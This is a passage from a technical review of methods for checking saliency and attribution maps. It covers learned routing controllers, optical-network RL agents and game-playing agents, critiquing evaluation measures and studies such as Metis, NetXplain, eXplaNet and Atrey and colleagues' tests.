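where D_o is the observed disagreement between rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is always the same, and 0 means it is random. Suppose a measure compares two maps on many routing decisions and prefers the same one in a share p of them. Alpha is then about (2p − 1)². A preference in 80% of decisions gives 0.36, and one in 60% gives only 0.04.

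Even when alpha is low, an average comparison over enough independent decisions can show that a measure usually scores one method's map higher. But that average is weak evidence about which map to trust for a particular packet, and an operator investigating a fault often cares about one packet. The inconsistency may also be real, since one method can work better in some situations and another in others.

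*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of these checks, repeats the warning that a reliable measure may still be invalid. For example, a measure that always preferred maps ranking distance highest would have an alpha of 1 even if the router ignored distance.

Tomsett and colleagues first tried testing the measures on simple models with known correct maps, but found that the results didn't indicate how the measures behaved on more complex models. A measure that works on the two-line routing formula therefore also needs to be checked on the trained network.

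### What complete and linear maps cannot settle

Some maps lack the information an operator needs, and no measure can supply it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the importance values add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's importance depends only on its own function and baseline.

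With a single baseline x′, these properties fix the importance of input j in such a model at

f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j),

where f_j is that input's function. The importance depends on the function's values at two points and not on its shape around the current input. The table shows three ways a neighbour's queue could affect its score. The queue holds 10 packets and the baseline is an empty queue.

| Effect of the queue on the score | Importance | Gradient at 10 packets | Effect of two more packets |
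|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.3 per packet | −3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Falls by 0.5 per packet up to 6, then stays flat | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls by 0.5 per packet up to 8, then rises by 0.5 per packet | −3 | +0.5 | +1 |

An operator who sees an importance of −3 cannot tell whether a longer queue would lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged. A routing model whose score stayed the same as the queue grew would be strange, but a neural network can represent one.

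The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the input can vary over a range around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of models includes functions that match the behaviour in question near the current input but behave differently elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who must use the map alone to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as a rising and a falling score. They judge the user's decision rule by its worst performance over all the models in the class. By that standard, no rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Conversely, models with different maps can behave identically near the current input.

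A worst-case result doesn't show how often real models cause these failures, but the paper also reports average-case failures, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

It recommends instead running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. One extra run with 12 packets in the queue would distinguish the three models in the table. For a wireless node with four neighbours, raising and lowering each of the 33 inputs and rescoring all five candidates would take 330 runs. Related inputs still have to change together, because changing one alone can produce an impossible input. Testing combinations takes many more runs, since 33 inputs form 528 pairs, so a map may still help in choosing which combinations to try.

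The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, and most methods work on linear models. Complete and linear maps can still be used to divide up the difference between two particular inputs. If the score is a sum of separate functions, integrated gradients with A's inputs as the baseline correctly predicts what happens when B takes A's queue length, because the operator is then asking about the baseline itself and not some other change.

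### Stability under small changes

Many researchers also test whether a map stays similar when its inputs change slightly. A stable map is easier to read on a live display, but a faithful map has to change when the model's behaviour changes.

The running example has such a point where v's distance is about 3.108. Below that value, the second line of the formula applies to B, and the packet goes to A. The table gives the gradient of B's lead over A on each side of that point.

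| Input | v's distance is 3.11 | v's distance is 3.10 |
|---|---|---|
| v's distance | 0 | +0.04 |
| B's stretch | −0.02 | 0 |
| A's stretch | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| B's distance | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| A's distance | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Three of the five entries differ between the two maps, yet both maps are exactly right. A map that always ranked B's distance first would be perfectly stable, but it would be wrong at 3.11, where B's stretch has the larger gradient and favours B over A.

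Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that stability tests should take the model's own output into account when deciding which inputs are similar. They treat x and x̃ as similar if

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ,

where F is the score of the predicted class and δ and ρ are chosen limits. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the maps of x and its similar inputs, so a low value means a stable map. To find similar images, they trained a separate image generator for each original.

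Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and poorly trained versions of image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An existing stability measure ranked integrated gradients last among the saliency methods for the well-trained model but fourth for the poorly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both. Kiourti and colleagues count this as an advantage because they want to judge a saliency method separately from the model. By Tomsett and colleagues' distinction, though, the matching order is evidence that the measure is consistent and doesn't show that its ranking is right.

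Their results also show that a stable method can have low fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well importance scores matched the effect of removing pixels. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had low stability but higher fidelity.

For a router, two inputs should count as similar only if the model chooses the same next hop for both, with nearly the same score margin. The individual scores can differ, since they can change without affecting the choice. This definition would exclude the pair of states in the table above, so a test that used it would not penalise a map for changing between them.

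Some unfair penalties would remain. Adding the tiny oscillation from the earlier example, 0.0001 sin(1000 d(u, D)), barely changes any score, but moving a neighbour by about 0.003 radio ranges can then change its distance gradient from −0.11 to +0.09. The gradient is correct in both places, and the model's outputs are almost the same. The map is unstable because it describes changes far smaller than those an operator cares about.

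### Choosing a measure before seeing the results

The operator's question should determine the measure, as well as the size of the changes it tests.

| Operator's question | Suitable test | Choice to make beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Which faulty input could send this packet elsewhere? | Introduce each fault in the original model and see whether the map ranks the influential inputs first | Which faults are realistic |
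| How would ten more packets in B's queue affect its lead? | Rerun the model; to test the map's prediction, use infidelity with ten-packet changes | Which related inputs change too |
| Which few inputs are enough for the model to choose B? | Sufficiency | What replaces the other inputs |
| Will similar decisions have similar maps on a display? | Stability among decisions with the same next hop | How close the inputs and margins must be |
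| Does the map depend on what the model learned? | Weight scrambling, as a yes-or-no test | Whether to compare signs |

Making these choices early matters because the measures often disagree. Suppose someone compares a worthless map with a random ranking on three independent measures, and the map has an even chance of scoring better on each. It will score better on at least one measure 87.5% of the time, so someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could usually make the map look better than random.

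A written plan should therefore name the main measure, the candidates to compare, the replacement values, the sample of decisions and the result that would count as a failure. Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend publishing the assumptions behind each map, including its baseline. Other measures can still help explain a surprising result if the tester reports all of them and identifies those added after the plan was written.

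## How have explanations of learned network control been checked so far?

No one appears to have published a test of gradient maps for a next-hop model. The closest evidence comes from other methods of explaining learned network controllers and from saliency maps of agents that play video games.

### Masks over paths and links

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Metis, which can explain a central routing optimiser. The optimiser chooses a complete route for every pair of nodes, using RouteNet, a graph neural network, to predict the delay on each path. Every hop is therefore fixed in advance, whereas with a next-hop model each node chooses the next hop when a packet arrives.

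Metis gives each combination of a route e and a link v on that route a mask value W_ev between 0 and 1. It weights the optimiser's inputs by these values and searches for the mask that minimises

ℓ(W) = D(Y_W, Y_I) + λ₁ Σ W_ev + λ₂ H(W).

Y_I is the output for the original inputs, Y_W is the output for the masked inputs, and D measures the difference between them. The second term penalises large mask values. H is the entropy of the mask, which is greatest when values are near 0.5, so the third term pushes them towards 0 or 1. A link keeps a high value only if lowering it would increase D by more than it would reduce the second and third terms combined.

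The search uses gradients, but its result reflects large changes to many inputs at once, unlike a gradient map. If two links carry duplicated information and either is enough to preserve the output, the penalties favour dropping one, so a low value doesn't show that the model ignored that link.

The highest value in the paper's example, 0.886, is for the link from node 6 to node 7 on the route 6→7→10→9. Of the three candidate routes from 6 to 9, the shortest starts with the link to node 7, and the other two start with the link to node 4. Meng and colleagues conclude that the optimiser chose node 7 because that route is shorter. This comes close to explaining a next hop, but the mask contains only the number 0.886, and people inferred the reason from the network diagram. The reason is therefore a hypothesis about the model, which one could test by adding a hop to the route through node 7 and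 checking whether the optimiser switches to node 4.

They also compared the masks with link traffic. The sum of the mask values on a link had a correlation of 0.81 with the traffic on it, which they take as a sign that the interpretations are reasonable. But both quantities grow with the number of routes that use the link. Suppose links carry nine routes on average, with a standard deviation of four, and the traffic on each route varies independently with a standard deviation equal to its mean. A mask that gave every link on every route the same value would then have a correlation of

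4 / √(4² + 9) = 0.8

with link traffic, although it would contain no information about what the optimiser used.

A rerouting test is more informative because its prediction could fail. Suppose an operator has to move traffic off its current route, and two detours leave that route at different nodes, each avoiding a different link. Meng and colleagues predicted that the detour avoiding the link with the higher mask value would have the longer delay. This was correct in 72% of 750 comparisons, where guessing would be right about half the time. They count another 19% as close to the prediction, although it was narrowly wrong in those cases.

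The rerouting result suggests that the masks are useful, but it measures network delays, not how the optimiser responds to altered inputs. Because the detours could differ in length, the result also needs to be compared with a simple rule, such as preferring the detour with fewer hops. A deletion test of the highest-valued links would check faithfulness more directly.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations can be wrong, but expect operators to spot the rare errors easily because the interpretations are concise. Operators may catch implausible explanations this way, but not unfaithful ones that seem plausible.

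### Predicting the masks with a second network

Metis repeats its search for every new traffic pattern. To avoid this, Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2021), in *NetXplain*, trained a second graph network to predict the masks in one step. They used it to explain RouteNet, which predicts delays and does not choose routes.

The second network starts with RouteNet's weights and a new output layer, and learns from masks computed by Metis. About 15,000 examples were enough, but at 98 seconds each, producing them one at a time would take 17 days. The table shows how closely the predicted masks matched those from Metis on 1,000 samples per network, and the average time to produce one mask.

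| Test network | Training networks | Mean difference from Metis | Metis | NetXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFNet, 14 nodes | NSFNet | 2.4% | 98 s | 0.012 s |
| GEANT2, 24 nodes | GEANT2 | 4.5% | 191 s | 0.029 s |
| GBN, 17 nodes | NSFNet and GEANT2 | 11% | 151 s | 0.021 s |

NetXplain was about 7,200 times faster on average. The percentages measure agreement with Metis, whose masks serve as the correct answers in the test. If a Metis mask is wrong about RouteNet, a NetXplain mask that matches it exactly will be wrong too.

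Small average differences can also change a ranking. The five highest mask values in the example from Meng and colleagues lie between 0.874 and 0.886, a spread of 1.4%, so an error of 2.4% could reorder them.

### Explaining a substitute model

Another approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the controller and then explain the simpler model. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for RL-based Networking Solutions* (Murcia, Caicedo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a pipeline called eXplaNet. The router it explains, RSIR, learns by reinforcement but stores its Q-values in a table instead of a deep network, so it has no gradients from which to compute a saliency map.

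Murcia and colleagues recorded Q-values under 16 traffic patterns on a simulated 23-node GÉANT network. They then trained four kinds of model to predict these values from each link's available bandwidth, delay and packet loss, and from information about the route. The best was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It accounted for 91% of the variation in Q-values (R² = 0.91), compared with 80% for linear regression. They computed Shapley values for the XGBoost model and concluded that bandwidth and delay influenced the router most.

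An explanation of a substitute model applies to the router only as far as the two behave alike, so their agreement has to be measured. An R² of 0.91 on Q-values is not enough evidence of agreement. Suppose 91% of the variation in Q-values comes from a packet's location and destination, and 9% from differences between the candidate next hops at each node. A substitute that predicted the first part perfectly but gave every candidate at a node the same score would still have an R² of 0.91, yet it could not explain why the router prefers one next hop to another.

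As with the two-line formula and its network, it matters more whether the two models agree on next hops, score margins and responses to changed inputs. Agreement on unusual decisions is especially informative, because many models will agree on the obvious ones. Meng and colleagues give an example from Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of streamed video. On a link of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best setting was 2,850, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between 1,850 and 4,300. A decision tree trained to imitate Pensieve made the same mistake. This is better evidence of agreement than the tree's overall performance, which was within 0.6% of Pensieve's. The tree might still respond differently to altered inputs, as the one for the VPN classifier did.

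In RSIR, bandwidth, delay and loss affect the Q-values through the reward and are not inputs to the choice of next hop. The reward is a weighted sum of the three, with equal weights. An input's typical contribution to such a sum depends on both its weight and how much it varies, so the low importance of packet loss may mean only that loss varied little in the recorded data.

### Better routing after a change in the reward

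Murcia and colleagues used the explanation to redesign the reward. They tried different weights, guided by each measurement's importance, and kept the two versions that performed best.

| Compared with the original router | Weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Weights 0.65, 0.35 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in route length, at best | 8.66% | 7.28% |
| Reduction in link delay during heavy traffic | 19% | 13% |
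| Reduction in packet loss, at best | 64% | 69% |
| Traffic patterns with lower packet loss | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The weights are for bandwidth, delay and loss, in that order. In light traffic, the original router had up to about 19% less delay than the new versions.

These improvements are useful to an operator whose network is often congested, but they don't show that the explanation was faithful. A search over several sets of weights may find a better one whether or not the explanation that guided it was correct. A false explanation could even help. Suppose the original router made little use of bandwidth, but an explanation wrongly identified bandwidth as the main factor in its decisions. Giving bandwidth more weight could then improve routing because the router had been using it too little.

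A useful control would be to repeat the search from each of the six possible orders of the three measurements, with the same number of trials for each. Murcia and colleagues similarly report that explanations based on linear substitutes led to worse routing. But such comparisons show which measurements are worth rewarding, not which ones the original router relied on.

### Route choices in optical networks

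Two studies of optical networks come closer to a next-hop test because they explain deep models that choose between candidates using a short list of measurements. For each connection request, the model either picks one of several complete routes or rejects the request. Each connection occupies a block of frequency slots along its route.

In *Towards Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Optical Networks*, Ayoub, Natalino and Monti (2024) trained three agents to assign each request to one of five routes or reject it. Each agent had 28 inputs: the requested bit rate, the two endpoints, and five measurements for each route, such as the number of free slots. The agents differed in whether they lost reward for failed requests and whether they could choose a route without enough capacity. Ayoub and colleagues then trained a random forest to imitate each agent and computed Shapley values for each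 forest.

| Agent | Forest's accuracy | Precision for rejections |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for failed requests | 0.84–0.94 | 0.75–1.00 |
| Penalty for failed requests | 0.77–0.91 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Penalty, with unavailable routes blocked | 0.84–0.94 | 0.75–1.00 |

Precision is the share of the forest's predicted rejections in which the agent did reject the request. The paper concludes that the forests imitate the agents closely, but its explanations focus on rejections, and in the worst case a third of the predicted rejections were wrong. Unlike eXplaNet, the study measured how often the forests' actions matched the agents'. It did not change the top-ranked inputs to see whether the agents' decisions changed.

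Mehyeddine, Natalino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Performance*, object that explanations of a substitute model are separate from the agent's actual policy. They instead computed Shapley values from the agent's own action probabilities to explain why it sometimes rejected requests that the network had room for. The agent had three routes and 18 inputs.

This removes the problem of the substitute but not the problem of missing inputs. The method uses the states the agent visited to estimate what it would do with some inputs hidden. This is a form of conditional replacement, which can give credit to inputs that the agent ignores.

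The interpretation of the results is also open to question. On one network, plenty of free capacity on the third route sometimes pushed the agent towards rejection, and Mehyeddine and colleagues suggest that it was strategically saving capacity for later. On another network, more free capacity on all three routes also pushed it towards rejection, but there they suspect a flaw in its reasoning. The patterns are similar, so the plots alone can't show which is strategy and which is error. Two tests in a simulator could. One would fill the third route and check whether the agent then accepts the request. The other would let the agent reject the original request and check whether later requests use the capacity it saved.

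On the second network, none of the Shapley values was negative, which the paper interprets as a general bias towards rejection. However, Shapley values add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known. If an agent rejects 90% of requests on average and has a 99% chance of rejecting this one, the values for all 18 inputs add up to 0.09. If it rejects 10% on average, they add up to 0.89. Large positive values for a rejection therefore suggest that the agent rejects requests less often in general. The agent's overall rejection rate would be a more direct measure of bias.

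Beechey, Smith and Şimşek developed the theory behind this method in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). They distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier work often confused them. In routing, these are the choice of next hop, the resulting delay and the Q-value. NetXplain and eXplaNet explain predictions, so even a perfect check of their explanations would not explain the choice of next hop.

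### Testing claims about game-playing agents

Researchers have directly tested saliency maps for learned policies in video games. Atrey and colleagues first reviewed how researchers used such maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Of these claims, 40 offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the 21 claims based on gradient maps had such evidence.

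They then tested three claims of their own, using agents trained on the games Breakout and Amidar. For each claim, they edited the state of the game and compared gradient maps with two other kinds of saliency map, one made by blurring part of the image and the other by hiding whole objects.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and their saliency maps then highlight it, so researchers have inferred that the agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient. Instead, it became less salient when they moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right.

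This is evidence against the claim about tunnels, but not necessarily against the saliency map. If the agent responds to tunnels only in certain places, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves.

The second test concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which the maps often highlighted. The researchers fixed the score, counted it down from 3,000, or repeatedly reset it to zero or to a random number. All of these changes reduced the agent's rewards, so the agent did use the score, as the maps suggested. But the reductions differed in size while the score's saliency stayed much the same, so the maps were a poor guide to how much changing the score would matter. For gradient maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.26 to 0.29 in the three cases reported, which accounts for at most 8% of the variation.

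The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency in gradient maps was between −0.06 and −0.15, so nearby enemies were only slightly more salient. When the researchers manually changed the enemies' positions, they reported a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly zero for all five enemies. A true correlation of zero would have a p-value of 1, so these zeros probably reflect saliency that never varied or a calculation that failed. This makes the evidence from gradient maps weaker here than it looks. The test also measured saliency without checking whether the agent dodged the enemies.

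Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. For a router, such a claim might be that A's queue has high importance because the model avoids long queues, so moving that queue to B should make the model send the packet to A. A simulation can then test this prediction.

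### Gradient maps judged by eye

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and three combinations of them on agents playing the video games Breakout and Seaquest. They judged the maps by eye and found that plain gradients were too noisy to be much use, while guided backpropagation gave the clearest and most stable results.

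The maps helped find real programming errors. One agent was scoring over 3,000 points in Seaquest, so there was no sign of a problem in its rewards. Its network had two branches, one estimating the value of the current state and the other the advantage of each action. The gradients in the value branch were strong but chaotic, which led the researchers to two mistakes in how they had connected that branch. The mistakes could be confirmed in the code, so this is better evidence than a map that merely looks right. It shows that gradients can reveal a badly connected network, but not that they correctly rank the inputs of a working one.

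Rosynski and colleagues also argue that guided backpropagation does not act as a mere edge detector in reinforcement learning, although Adebayo and colleagues found that it does in image classifiers. Their maps looked different for well-trained and poorly trained agents, which is some evidence that the maps depend on what the agent has learned. But Rosynski and colleagues did not repeat the test behind the earlier finding, which involves scrambling the weights of a trained model.

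Their most relevant finding for next hops is that, although Grad-CAM can explain a particular action, they saw no connection between the regions it highlighted and the action the agent took. For example, it did not single out the fish that the submarine was about to avoid. One possible reason is that each map explained a single action's score. In networks with two branches, the value of the state adds the same amount to every action's Q-value, as shared inputs can do in routing. The separate gradient maps fit this explanation, since the oxygen supply stood out slightly more in the value branch and the submarine itself in the advantage branch. A margin map would remove this shared amount.

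### Benchmarks for learned policies

Later benchmarks replaced visual judgement with measurements. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared maps for agents playing four games. It scrambled the agents' weights layer by layer and recomputed the maps for 1,000 states of each game. It also used an insertion test, but left out a deletion test because the methods it compared already make their maps by removing parts of the image, which is too similar to deletion. Gradient maps are not made this way, so they avoid the overlap unless the test uses very small changes.

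*XRL-Bench* (2024) is closer to routing because some of its agents receive a table of measurements rather than an image. For these agents, integrated gradients and two gradient-based versions of SHAP matched the agents' behaviour significantly better than methods that change inputs and rerun the agent, including SARFA. This is the most encouraging result so far for gradient maps of policies with few inputs.

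Two features of the benchmark make the result less certain. It ranked the inputs by both the size and the signed value of their importance, then kept whichever ranking scored better, which can make a method look more accurate than it is. SARFA's changes also differ from those in the test, which may account for part of the gap. Doing better than another method doesn't show that a map is accurate enough for an operator to act on.

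*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applied gradients and SHAP to an agent that controls an industrial compressed-air system using inputs such as pressure and forecasts. It plotted SHAP values against the inputs, partly to see whether the agent had learned physically plausible relationships. This check can reveal a badly trained agent, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful.

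### From pixels to network measurements

Atrey and colleagues' procedure carries over well to routing. A game-playing agent typically receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and people must decide which pixels make up an enemy or a tunnel. A router's inputs already have names, which removes that source of subjectivity, and there are few enough of them to change each one in turn. Subjectivity remains when people describe a pattern in the inputs as "avoiding congestion" or "saving capacity", because such descriptions predict behaviour that the map does not show.

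The noise that Rosynski and colleagues saw would be harder to spot in a list of 21 numbers than in an image. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so scattered gradients are visible in an image. A list has no such layout, so an unreliable gradient map can look tidy. Testing whether the map stays stable across similar decisions would reveal the noise.

Not every router can fail the way the Breakout agent did, by responding to a tunnel in one place but not another. The wireless model of Manfredi and colleagues scores all neighbours with the same function, so if neighbours A and B swap all their own inputs, they also swap scores. The optical agents have separate inputs and outputs for each route, so they could treat the same conditions differently on their first and third routes.

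In routing, unlike in these games, researchers can also test saliency maps on trained networks whose rules are known, such as the one that matched greedy forwarding and the one with a ten-parameter circuit.

A routing model's inputs can be out of date, which is rarely a problem with images. In Manfredi and colleagues' networks of mobile devices, a node calculates many of its inputs from information its neighbours send. *Continual Learning to Generalize Forwarding Strategies for Diverse Mobile Wireless Networks* (2025) notes that this information can become out of date when devices seldom meet, and that a model may then do better to ignore it. A saliency map that gives a neighbour's queue no importance could therefore be correct even though queues matter in general.

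This also affects tests that edit the network in a simulator. If a tester adds 20 packets to A's queue and immediately reruns the model at v, the next hop will not change, because v still has the old queue length. The tester can either wait for A's next update, by which time other inputs may have changed, or edit the queue length that v has on record. Editing the record tests the model's response to the reported queue length, which is what a saliency map describes.
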